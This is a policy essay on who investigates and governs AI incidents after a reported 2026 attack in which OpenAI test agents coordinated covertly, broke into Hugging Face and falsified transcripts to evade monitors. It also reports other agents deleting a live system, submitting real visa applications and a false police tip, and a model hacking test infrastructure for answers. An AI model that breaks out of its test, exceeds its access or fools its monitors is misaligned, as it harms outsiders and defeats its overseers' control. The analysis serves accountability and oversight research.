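Much of the legal dispute over the July attack depends on what OpenAI could have foreseen, and a judge cannot settle that from the agents' conduct alone. Someone has to explain why the agents looked for one another, why they broke into Hugging Face, and what people at the company had reason to expect. Few organisations can do this, and if courts, legislators and the public come to depend on them, those organisations will gain authority without anyone having to decide who deserves blame.

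Accident investigators gained influence over transport by explaining accidents, and some people expect technical regulators and the public bodies that test AI models to gain influence in a similar way. But explaining an incident does not by itself give anyone power over the company that caused it. An investigator also needs evidence, which the developer holds, and somebody has to act on the findings. In 2026 the organisations that did most to explain the July attack had no legal powers, and most of the bodies with such powers had to rely on others' findings.

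### How a no-fault investigation works

A no-fault investigation establishes what caused an accident to prevent a repeat, and leaves blame to others. Investigators first secure the records so that no one can lose or change them. They interview the people involved, often under rules that give some protection against their statements being used to punish them. They then trace the event back to the conditions that made it possible, such as unclear instructions, badly designed equipment or missed warnings. Finally, they publish the causes and recommend changes. Prosecutors and injured people can still bring cases, but they may have to rely on other evidence. American law, for example, bars the use of federal air-crash investigators' reports as evidence in damages lawsuits.

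This arrangement is meant to get information that people would otherwise keep to themselves. Some OpenAI staff advised letting the June run continue, and investigators would want to ask them what they thought the message board was, whom they told about it, and whether they felt free to stop a test that colleagues were waiting for. A lawyer would probably advise them to tell a prosecutor as little as possible. They might speak openly to an investigator who cannot punish them, and their answers could do more than a conviction to prevent another escape.

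Companies have similar reasons to stay quiet. Buie-Moltz (2026) interviewed two professors at the University of Virginia's business school for *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*. Timothy Laseter thought the worst outcome would be companies hiding weaknesses for fear that reporting them would automatically bring punishment or a shutdown. Chris Parker compared AI incidents to product recalls, where a company often discovers a defect that customers and regulators cannot see.

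The argument for leniency is stronger for near misses than for attacks on outsiders. OpenAI could not have hidden the July attack for long, because Hugging Face had its own logs and had already reported the break-in. Outsiders are unlikely to hear about an agent that escapes without harming them, so leniency may be the only way to get such escapes reported. A sensible rule might protect developers that promptly report near misses and leave serious harm to the courts.

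Staff also need protection from their employer, which an investigator cannot promise. Nguyen and colleagues report that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. Whatever the reasons, other employees will have noticed. An outsider who works at the company's invitation can do little to prevent retaliation, but a legislature can forbid it.

METR has proposed a way to run such investigations for AI. According to The Decoder, METR had collected 44 cases in which agents from leading companies defied their users' wishes, escaped from tests or made up results. It wants companies to track incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. Those researchers would need to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

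Investigators who can run the model can put it into the same situation thousands of times, changing one detail at a time to see what makes it misbehave. Crash investigators can't repeat a plane crash this way. AI investigators could test, for example, whether the July agents would have attacked Hugging Face if their tasks had been solvable.

### What METR and Redwood were allowed to examine

The inquiry by METR and Redwood Research could not use this method because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the internal research model, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers could not use the model either. Deactivating and encrypting the model was a reasonable way to contain a dangerous system, but it meant that nobody outside OpenAI could replay what the model had done.

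The investigators could not search OpenAI's infrastructure for evidence, but they could ask for more data and received several additional datasets. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could study the agents' logs only in the company's offices, according to a New York Times report that ran in The Indian Express as *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

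Access made a large difference to what the investigators understood. OpenAI originally offered them two days. On their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a broader search for agents that had used the message board and provided 1,196 transcripts. Ajeya Cotra of METR told the newspaper that the team's view had "changed in big ways" over the six days. She said they didn't understand the complicated way the agents had organised themselves until the last day.

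The agreed questions left out much of what a court or regulator would want to know. METR did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security compromise went, or how the behaviour arose in training. It also did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or planned repairs. The agents' later break-in at OpenAI's internal research cluster was out of scope too, though Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, thought it was probably more important than the attack on Hugging Face for judging how serious the affair was.

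METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not try to confirm its claims. The public must therefore rely almost entirely on OpenAI's own account for most of the chronology of warnings from May to July, which is the main evidence about what the company could have foreseen. The chronology is damaging to OpenAI, which makes it more credible, but a company can admit some failures and omit others.

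OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. The investigators' private report to OpenAI included more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, but the company let them publish only 30 word for word, so they paraphrased others. METR stated that, apart from redactions it pointed out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

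METR also depends on good relations with developers, and it did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators after the next incident. It admitted that these concerns affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although it stood by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to enter would have much less reason to worry about whether developers would invite it again.

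Another problem was that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read the transcripts. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository under an innocent-looking description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious. When the investigators asked a second copy of Sol to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning. Human investigators could not have read so much material in six days, and any public body that takes on this work will face the same difficulty.

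### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works inside a developer and studies its systems before anything goes wrong. METR and Redwood tried this at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, partly overlapping with the investigation. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff.

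The two researchers found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. This is the best evidence from 2026 that outside experts can find dangers a developer has missed. But the public saw only a broad summary of their 61-page report. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers had no right to reveal what it had removed. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

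In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. On November 16, the day California sued, OpenAI announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It presented the agreements as part of its commitments under a voluntary White House accord.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can choose which employees Apollo speaks to, and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR proposed in October, when METR said outside researchers should ideally have access comparable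 to an employee's.

Apollo's terms are nevertheless better than those of the summer pilot. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developer and whether its safeguards would detect this. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

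Apollo still has a harder time using what employees tell it, because it can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This gives the public a useful warning, but a company with something to hide might well accept the embarrassment.

All these arrangements depend on OpenAI's consent, as does its new process for disclosing incidents, under which any employee can flag a suspected case. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* describes deadlines of six business days for cases ready to publish and 12 for those needing a minor investigation. More complex cases, which outsiders most need to hear about, can take longer, especially if they involve third parties.

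Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals more AI misadventures* quotes OpenAI as writing that decisions about AI development need evidence that people outside AI companies "can examine for themselves". An evaluator who cannot publish the evidence behind a finding does not meet that standard, although a credible evaluator's summary is more useful than the company's own.

### Government testing bodies

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is the clearest example of the kind of expert body that this view expects to gain authority. In July the institute reported that a model had tried to break into its testing infrastructure to find the answers to an impossible test (Porcaro, 2026, *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*). OpenAI's agents behaved similarly, which suggests that impossible tasks can provoke such behaviour in other test environments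 and that OpenAI's setup is not the whole explanation. Only an organisation that tests models itself could have supplied this comparison.

On August 4, the institute published an incident report about agents that had exceeded their authorisation during its own cyber tests. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler compared it with the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic and concluded that the three events had materially different circumstances and control failures. It warned that treating them alike would lead to the wrong repairs. The institute's report also shows that public testers can cause incidents. If a safety institute became the main investigator of AI accidents, another body would have to investigate accidents in the institute's own tests.

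The institute cannot force a company to hand over a model, and it cannot block a release. Its influence depends on developers giving it access and on ministers listening to its advice. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, is in a similar position. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and helps write technical standards, but these agreements do not allow it to demand evidence or block a release.

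Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* reports that the White House asked OpenAI to restrict a new model to government-approved users, shortly after an order set up "nominally voluntary" reviews of new releases. Technical staff may advise on such decisions without gaining much authority, because a request from the White House carries political weight that a testing body's findings lack.

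### Laws on audits and incident reports

Legislators can give technical bodies the powers they lack, for example by requiring audits, in which an outside organisation regularly checks whether a developer follows its own safety rules or those set by law. Investigations usually follow accidents, but an auditor could have asked before July whether OpenAI's monitors covered its most dangerous tests and who had the authority to stop a run.

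California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and describe how they use outside assessors, but the law as passed in 2025 does not require them to commission an audit. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days, and the law protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

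The July attack may not have counted as such an incident. Under the California law, a loss of control qualifies only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also qualify, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not to provoke deception, so OpenAI might have had to report the agents' attempts to falsify their records. But the state would have to show that these attempts made a catastrophe materially more likely. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that state laws may be poorly suited to such events.

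Two days after OpenAI admitted its role, members of Congress from both parties introduced two bills. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits, risk management, incident reports and continuing assessments of advanced AI developers. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow or shut down certain powerful systems, and would let federal officials intervene in an emergency. Both bills were still proposals in early September. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said he could not know whether the July attack was unprecedented because companies report such incidents only voluntarily.

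*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) makes the broader case for such laws. Developers largely decide for themselves how to evaluate their models, how safe a model must be before release, and what outsiders learn about failures. Audits would take some of these decisions away from them. But auditors whom the developer chooses and pays may be reluctant to lose a client, so an audit law would help most if a public body approved the auditors and saw their full reports.

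The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

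Yet these powers may not cover the July attack. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the attack probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model goes on the market. That exemption fits the internal research model, which OpenAI never meant to release. It is less clear whether it covers the small share of agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had made publicly available. LawAI wants regulators to read the Act in light of its purpose so that similar incidents do not go unreported.

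Exempting tests made sense when legislators assumed a model could do little harm before release. That assumption is unsafe when an agent can leave its test environment, and some of the most dangerous models may never go on the market. Unless legislators or judges narrow the exemption, the regulator with the most power over AI models may have no authority over the incidents that worry people most.

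### Inquiries that can demand evidence

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, and a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley each opened an inquiry that covers the incident. Nguyen and colleagues also list separate inquiries by the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. These bodies can demand documents and testimony even if OpenAI doesn't want to cooperate. But their powers work slowly, as the California attorney general's complaint about OpenAI's answers to his subpoenas suggests.

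Fifteen states went further in a joint letter, summarised in the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They told OpenAI to preserve all relevant records, protect employees who report harmful conduct, and immediately stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that such testing was safe. The letter only makes demands, so OpenAI could lawfully continue testing unless a court ordered it to stop.

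Pennsylvania's announcement states that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, but OpenAI was testing the model internally, so product law would probably not apply. Mistakes like this are a reason to expect prosecutors and legislators to come to rely on technical specialists, as this view predicts.

Other countries also have reason to ask questions. LawAI cites a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal as another example of the risk that incidents go unreported. Australian parliamentary committees can summon witnesses and documents but would struggle to enforce a summons against staff in California.

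| Body | Can it compel evidence? | Can it stop a model or a test? |
|---|---|---|
| METR, Redwood and other invited evaluators | No | No, but they can publish findings within agreed limits |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | No, it advises |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No | No, it advises |
| European Commission | Yes, for models that the AI Act covers | It can restrict or withdraw a model on the European market, but tests before release are probably exempt |
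| FTC | Yes | Only through a formal order, a settlement or a court |
| Senate subcommittee | Yes, by subpoena | No, but it can propose legislation |
| State attorneys general | Yes, by subpoena | Only through a settlement or a court |
| Australian parliamentary committees | Yes, but with difficulty against people abroad | No |
| Federal officials under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act | Not the bill's main purpose | Yes, in an emergency |

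### The "model hazards" objection

Nguyen, Erie Meyer, Adam Pickersgill and Mihir Kshirsagar think that experts on model behaviour should not lead these inquiries. In a report for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, they treat the July attack as a case of "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards for which a company can be held accountable in the ordinary way.

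Nguyen and colleagues reason that a model's outputs result from processes and decisions that people are responsible for. OpenAI's managers set the agents' goals and chose the safeguards, and the company reported that it had deliberately loosened its rules for some kinds of work. An inquiry that begins by asking why the agents misbehaved treats the attack as a scientific puzzle, novel and hard to predict, which is how OpenAI would want a court to see it. Nguyen and colleagues therefore warn that such inquiries "risk building the company's defense for it". They would instead begin with the decisions that managers made and ask who was responsible for each.

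This worry is realistic because even California, which no longer accepts "the AI did it" as a defence, still lets defendants argue that the harm was unforeseeable. OpenAI could quote a long technical account of surprising cooperation between agents to argue that nobody could have expected it. Familiar phrases such as "going rogue" also help the company. Fortune (2026) called them convenient for developers because they suggest that agents act independently of the people who built them. OpenAI expressed the same idea more technically when it wrote that the models took actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

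Researchers not writing about July have raised a similar concern. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that policies focused only on models could neglect failures of human oversight. It finds that the harm recorded so far has been only weakly connected to how capable a model was. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue that auditing individual models addresses the right question at the wrong level, because serious failures come from how agents interact with their surroundings and with one another.

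Safety institutes also have an interest in the answer, because an organisation that specialises in testing models will tend to see accidents as problems with models, and will gain staff and influence if governments agree. METR's 91-page account of the July attack illustrates the danger. It describes the agents' projects and reasoning in great detail, but does not assess the safeguards that people at OpenAI switched off.

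### What studying the models revealed

However, OpenAI chose that limit, and METR's method did not require it. METR proposes that future investigations include the training data, which OpenAI's terms excluded. Even within those terms, several findings linked the agents' behaviour to human decisions.

METR traced how supposedly isolated agents had made contact. They all installed software packages from the same internal service, which did not keep different users' activity separate, so each agent could see traces of the others. Whoever connected the agents to this service made an ordinary engineering mistake. OpenAI researchers also told METR that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. Investigators could ask when each researcher learned of this and whether anyone told the people planning the July tests.

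The research model's behaviour also reflects choices OpenAI made in training. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, report that OpenAI had trained it to be more persistent than many other models and to work more collaboratively with other agents. Both qualities are useful in a product, and the agents showed both in July. Axios adds that OpenAI found signs that its training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the conduct behind the attack, since agents in one training run increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment. An account of the attack that covered only management's response to the alerts would miss these earlier human decisions.

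Some findings also help show which safeguards could have worked. METR found that the agents falsified transcripts on a small scale by showing a different command from the one they had run. A monitor that reads transcripts could therefore miss a determined agent. An inquiry that looked only at management would probably have recommended only switching on the monitors. Küsters is even more doubtful about monitoring agents' written reasoning. He argues that being able to detect misconduct in one transcript does not mean a company can raise useful alerts across millions.

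Starting from human decisions can also go wrong. Medsker and Virmani describe an outage at Amazon in December 2025, when the company's coding agent, Kiro, had to fix a defect in a service and did so by deleting the live system and rebuilding it. Customers in mainland China lost the service for 13 hours. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. That explanation starts with a human decision, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend, but it focuses on the person nearest to the accident. Asking why Kiro treated deleting a live system as a reasonable repair would have pointed towards Kiro's designers.

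Nguyen and colleagues are right that an inquiry should look beyond the model, and that investigators should legally compel managers to answer questions about the July 7 restart. The FTC and the attorneys general can compel answers, but they need experts to tell them which answers are technically plausible. METR can do the technical work but has to accept the developer's terms. Medsker and Virmani propose a specialised body to decide disputes about AI failures, with the expertise to trace causes across several systems. No such body existed when they wrote in August, so investigators in 2026 had to combine public powers with private expertise case by case.

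## The view that national-security agencies take control

Intelligence agencies, the armed forces and the federal police already have staff who can trace an intruder through a computer network, and legal powers to compel evidence that METR has to ask for. Some people therefore expect them to take charge when an AI agent does serious harm, and a few expect the government to end up controlling the developers as well.

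### Why an agent looks like an enemy

An AI agent attacking a computer looks much like a human hacker to the computer's owner. It steals passwords, disguises what it is doing and moves from one machine to the next. Hugging Face reported the attack it suffered to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI's tests were behind it.

Governments try to deter hackers by threatening punishment and prosecuting those they catch. An AI agent has no reason to fear prison and no court can try it, so officials can only stop it, for example by blocking its traffic, seizing the servers it runs on or ordering a company to switch off a model. Courts judge what somebody has already done, whereas security agencies exist largely to carry out urgent commands like these. On this view, an attack without a culprit therefore moves authority from the courts to security agencies.

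The argument overlooks the agent's owner, the person or company that built it and pays for its computers. The owner can respond to threats, stand trial and obey orders. In July, OpenAI ended the danger by shutting down its own tests and models, and no public account suggests that a government agency had to disable anything. The argument therefore applies mainly when the owner is unknown, or cannot or will not stop the agent.

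Urgency alone does not explain why people would accept soldiers or spies in charge, because civilians could also give the commands. Health officials can order a quarantine without treating a virus as an enemy, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal agency that helps American companies recover from computer break-ins, is civilian.

### Securitization

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, explains how a problem becomes securitized. A speaker, usually someone with authority, claims that something threatens the survival of a state, an economy or another thing that people value. The speaker argues that ordinary politics cannot deal with the threat and that the government must be free to break its normal rules. The problem is securitized only if an audience accepts this argument.

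The theory applies whether or not the threat is real. The government need not use exceptional powers, as long as the audience would accept them as legitimate. Speakers persuade an audience more easily when they hold high office and when the threat resembles something people already fear, such as enemy tanks. AI agents that break into government databases are a good example of such a threat, because people already fear hackers. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally preferred to keep problems within ordinary politics, where people can argue about them openly.

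Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, argued that the July attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. In his lectures, which appeared as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he said the main differences were that the agents did not see humans as obstacles and did not aim to seize complete control. He warned that a swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as the following year.

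Christiano claimed there was a threat to the survival of governments, but the remedies he proposed were transparency, shared safety standards, international coordination and probably a slowdown. None of these requires putting an intelligence agency in charge. A speaker can therefore persuade people that the danger is grave without persuading them that security agencies should deal with it.

The president, a more powerful speaker, treats outpacing China as more important than public concerns about AI and has called fears over the technology a "hoax", according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). People who fear China want American developers to move faster, whereas those who fear escaping agents want to restrain them. If the public and Congress accept the president's claim about China, it becomes harder to win exceptional powers over the developers.

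### What the forecasts depend on

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the American government to have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work, by 2027 or 2028. He thought the government's relationship with AI companies might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, private firms that build what the state orders. He did not think officials would have to seize the companies.

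Aschenbrenner's main reason was China, because he thought private companies could not keep its spies out. He also doubted that a company should control something as dangerous as superintelligence, and he wanted a government chain of command. He expected the mood in Washington to change quickly once officials realized how powerful AI had become, as it did over Covid-19 in early 2020.

In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis expected a more gradual process, in which the government would gain influence through contracts, security requirements, export restrictions and a say in how companies run their projects. They thought full public ownership unlikely. On this account, a company could keep its shareholders and chief executive while losing control over its most important decisions.

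In *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, Chinese spies steal a leading American model, and the government responds by tightening security at the company that made it. Later, someone leaks evidence that the company's newest system is pursuing aims its makers did not intend. After a public outcry, officials join company executives on a committee that oversees the project. The public knows throughout which company built the system, so the government does not step in because there is no one to blame.

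Rivalry does not always lead to a government project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against an American crash programme because it could provoke China to retaliate or race. They expected states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any attempt to gain a decisive lead.

RAND, an American research organisation, considered an incident much more like July's. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that governments and developers prepare to detect an AI that has escaped human control, alert the right people and contain it. It does not predict that security agencies will take over AI companies.

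| Work | What sets off state action | Does it depend on the absence of a culprit? | Does it depend on a foreign rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Fear of China, and of AI too powerful for a company to control | No | Mainly |
| Cheng and Katzke | AI becomes important to national security | No | Partly, because rivalry makes control more urgent |
| *AI 2027* | Theft by China, then a leak about a system with unintended aims | No | Largely |
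| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | A rival state nears a decisive lead | No | Yes |
| RAND | An AI escapes human control | Partly, because nobody may have intended the harm | No |

The forecasts of the most extensive state control therefore do not depend on an incident for which no one can be blamed. Such an incident could still make that control more likely by frightening the audience that must consent before AI is treated as a security threat. But if rivalry and military use are the main causes, we would expect the government to use its strongest powers in disputes over those subjects, whether or not an agent has escaped, and it did so in the first half of 2026.

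### Powers used before the July attack

Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, describe a dispute that arose because Anthropic wanted to bar the military from using its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, Trump directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that his department would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. Anthropic sued. One court permanently blocked a key designation, but an appeals court upheld another that still lets the Defense Department remove the company's products from its systems.

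On June 12, the Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, then lifted the controls on June 30. According to Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards, and the restriction on foreign access forced a shutdown of the systems. A civilian department had used national-security powers to decide who could use a company's product, much as Cheng and Katzke expected.

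The White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, goes further in limiting the companies' control of their models. It requires security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that companies cannot disable AI systems that American forces depend on, and cannot make material changes to them without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum also aims to speed up AI adoption and protect advanced models from foreign theft and manipulation, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

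This provision could matter greatly after an incident. In July, OpenAI could contain its research model by switching it off. If the military depended on a similar model, the developer might need the government's agreement before switching off the military's copy. The rule makes sense because soldiers should not lose a system in the middle of an operation. But it gives the government a veto over one of the developer's most important safety measures, and the government obtained that veto before any public incident of this kind.

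Trump's executive order of June 2 was less strict, giving the government an "early look" at powerful models without creating mandatory licensing, according to the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, still saw the order and the memorandum as a move towards a "custodial" stance by an administration that had previously given companies relative freedom.

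The order did not give the security agencies full control over AI. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* notes that the order gives no role to the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security policy. The White House's science office, a civilian body, has a say in developing a classified test of models' hacking abilities. Because the test is classified, outsiders cannot check it. However, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that the order also left out the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Civilian technical experts thus lost influence, but the security council did not gain any.

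On July 15, the administration announced a group for AI developers and companies that run essential services to share information about software flaws (Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). The White House (2026) said the initiative, Gold Eagle, relied on the government's "existing authorities and resources". It involves the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security as well as the Pentagon. Hugging Face disclosed its attack the next day.

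### The accord of September 29

The first major step after the July attack left the companies in charge of the safety of their own models. On September 29, Trump and executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies agreed to outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on how their models behave, but the accord appears to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*.

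Officials later set dates for some of the promises. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3 the signatories agreed to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and said they would aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by then. The dates make it easier to embarrass a company that does nothing, but the companies still choose their auditors and run their own controls.

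Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reports that officials believe audits and reports to boards can be as effective as traditional regulation because of their consequences under securities law. Directors who receive a damaging audit may face lawsuits if their company then misleads investors about it. The threat of these lawsuits protects investors more than strangers whose computers an agent has attacked. A company could also tell investors the truth about a dangerous test and continue it.

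### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who coordinates America's spy agencies. DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Clayton now leads broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. Someone who expected security agencies to take over could reasonably point to this appointment, because an intelligence chief does not normally decide how software companies test their products.

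Trump may have picked Clayton as much for his experience with companies as for his current office. Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and was later the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. When he discussed AI with The Wall Street Journal, his model was finance, where regulators worked with the industry to develop ways of measuring risk.

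The other three leaders are FTC chair Andrew Ferguson; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering. The Force also includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, rather than to the Pentagon or the National Security Council.

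The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days to decide how the government should handle AI (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). That period ends in mid-February 2027. The task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on the risks to cybersecurity and biosecurity, and on what it called model control and accountability. It did not discuss new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

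The Force divided its work between security and civilian officials. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Michael leads a committee on reporting and response, Kupor one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson one on law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing. So a Pentagon official is designing the system through which developers will warn the government of breaches, but civilian agencies would punish developers that break the law.

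This arrangement could still favour the security agencies. Whoever receives the first warning of an incident can influence how others see it, and civilian investigators may depend on what the Pentagon passes on. A warning system also gives officials information about developers' private tests that they did not have before. How much authority the agencies gain will depend on whether reporting becomes compulsory and whether the FTC and state authorities see the reports.

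### The warning to Anthropic

The Force first acted after an incident in which the AI's owner was known. On October 8, Anthropic told officials that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department's live website. The department had not processed any of them, and nobody had hacked its systems. In a similar case Anthropic described, a model could not use a dummy government form and filled in the real one instead. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) also describes a false murder tip that another Claude model sent to Philadelphia police on July 18. Anthropic found the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7.

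The Force responded on October 9 by warning all AI companies that reporting incidents and repairing the damage was "not optional". According to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, it called the duty critical to national security and demanded that Anthropic compensate anyone it had harmed and cooperate with state and federal law enforcement. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes its leaders as warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

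No other official statement of late 2026 comes as close to securitizing misbehaving agents. Senior officials presented small incidents that nobody had ordered as a matter of national security. But they held Anthropic responsible and told it what to do, as a consumer regulator might have done, rather than claiming that the agents left nobody to hold responsible. They also named no penalty for refusing, so the "not optional" duty depended on the companies' fear of what the government might do next.

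### The Justice Department task force

The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on November 5, under a memorandum dated October 13. Department leaders run it, and its members come from several parts of the department, including the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the National Security Division. Its job is to organise the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommend priorities and keep offices from interfering with one another's work.

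Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) identifies a modest change in who controls investigations. At the task force's request, federal prosecutors should notify it when they want to open an AI case and before they seek charges or settle. The memorandum does not appear to require the task force's approval, but Bracewell expects the process to slow investigations and notes that it gives a company's lawyers another place to argue their case.

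The power to coordinate can therefore restrain prosecutors as well as help them. If prosecutors in San Francisco wanted to charge OpenAI over the July attack, officials in Washington could hear about it in advance and discourage them. The officials could instead provide experts and keep offices from duplicating work. Bracewell, a law firm writing for businesses, reasonably concludes that the task force's impact remains to be seen.

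The memorandum is mainly about people who misuse AI. It names foreign states, international criminal organisations, and individuals or companies that commit fraud or other crimes. A developer whose agents escaped could fall into the last group if it broke the law, but the obstacles to prosecuting OpenAI under hacking law remain. The task force does not give prosecutors a new crime to charge, so it does little to fill the gap left when an agent acts on its own.

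The task force may even weaken other institutions that could respond. It absorbed a group that the Justice Department set up in January to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The department could therefore try to challenge California's ban on the autonomy defence and its incident-reporting law. Developers would gain most from a victory, which would reduce the authority of state courts and regulators without giving intelligence agencies any more.

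### New names and real powers

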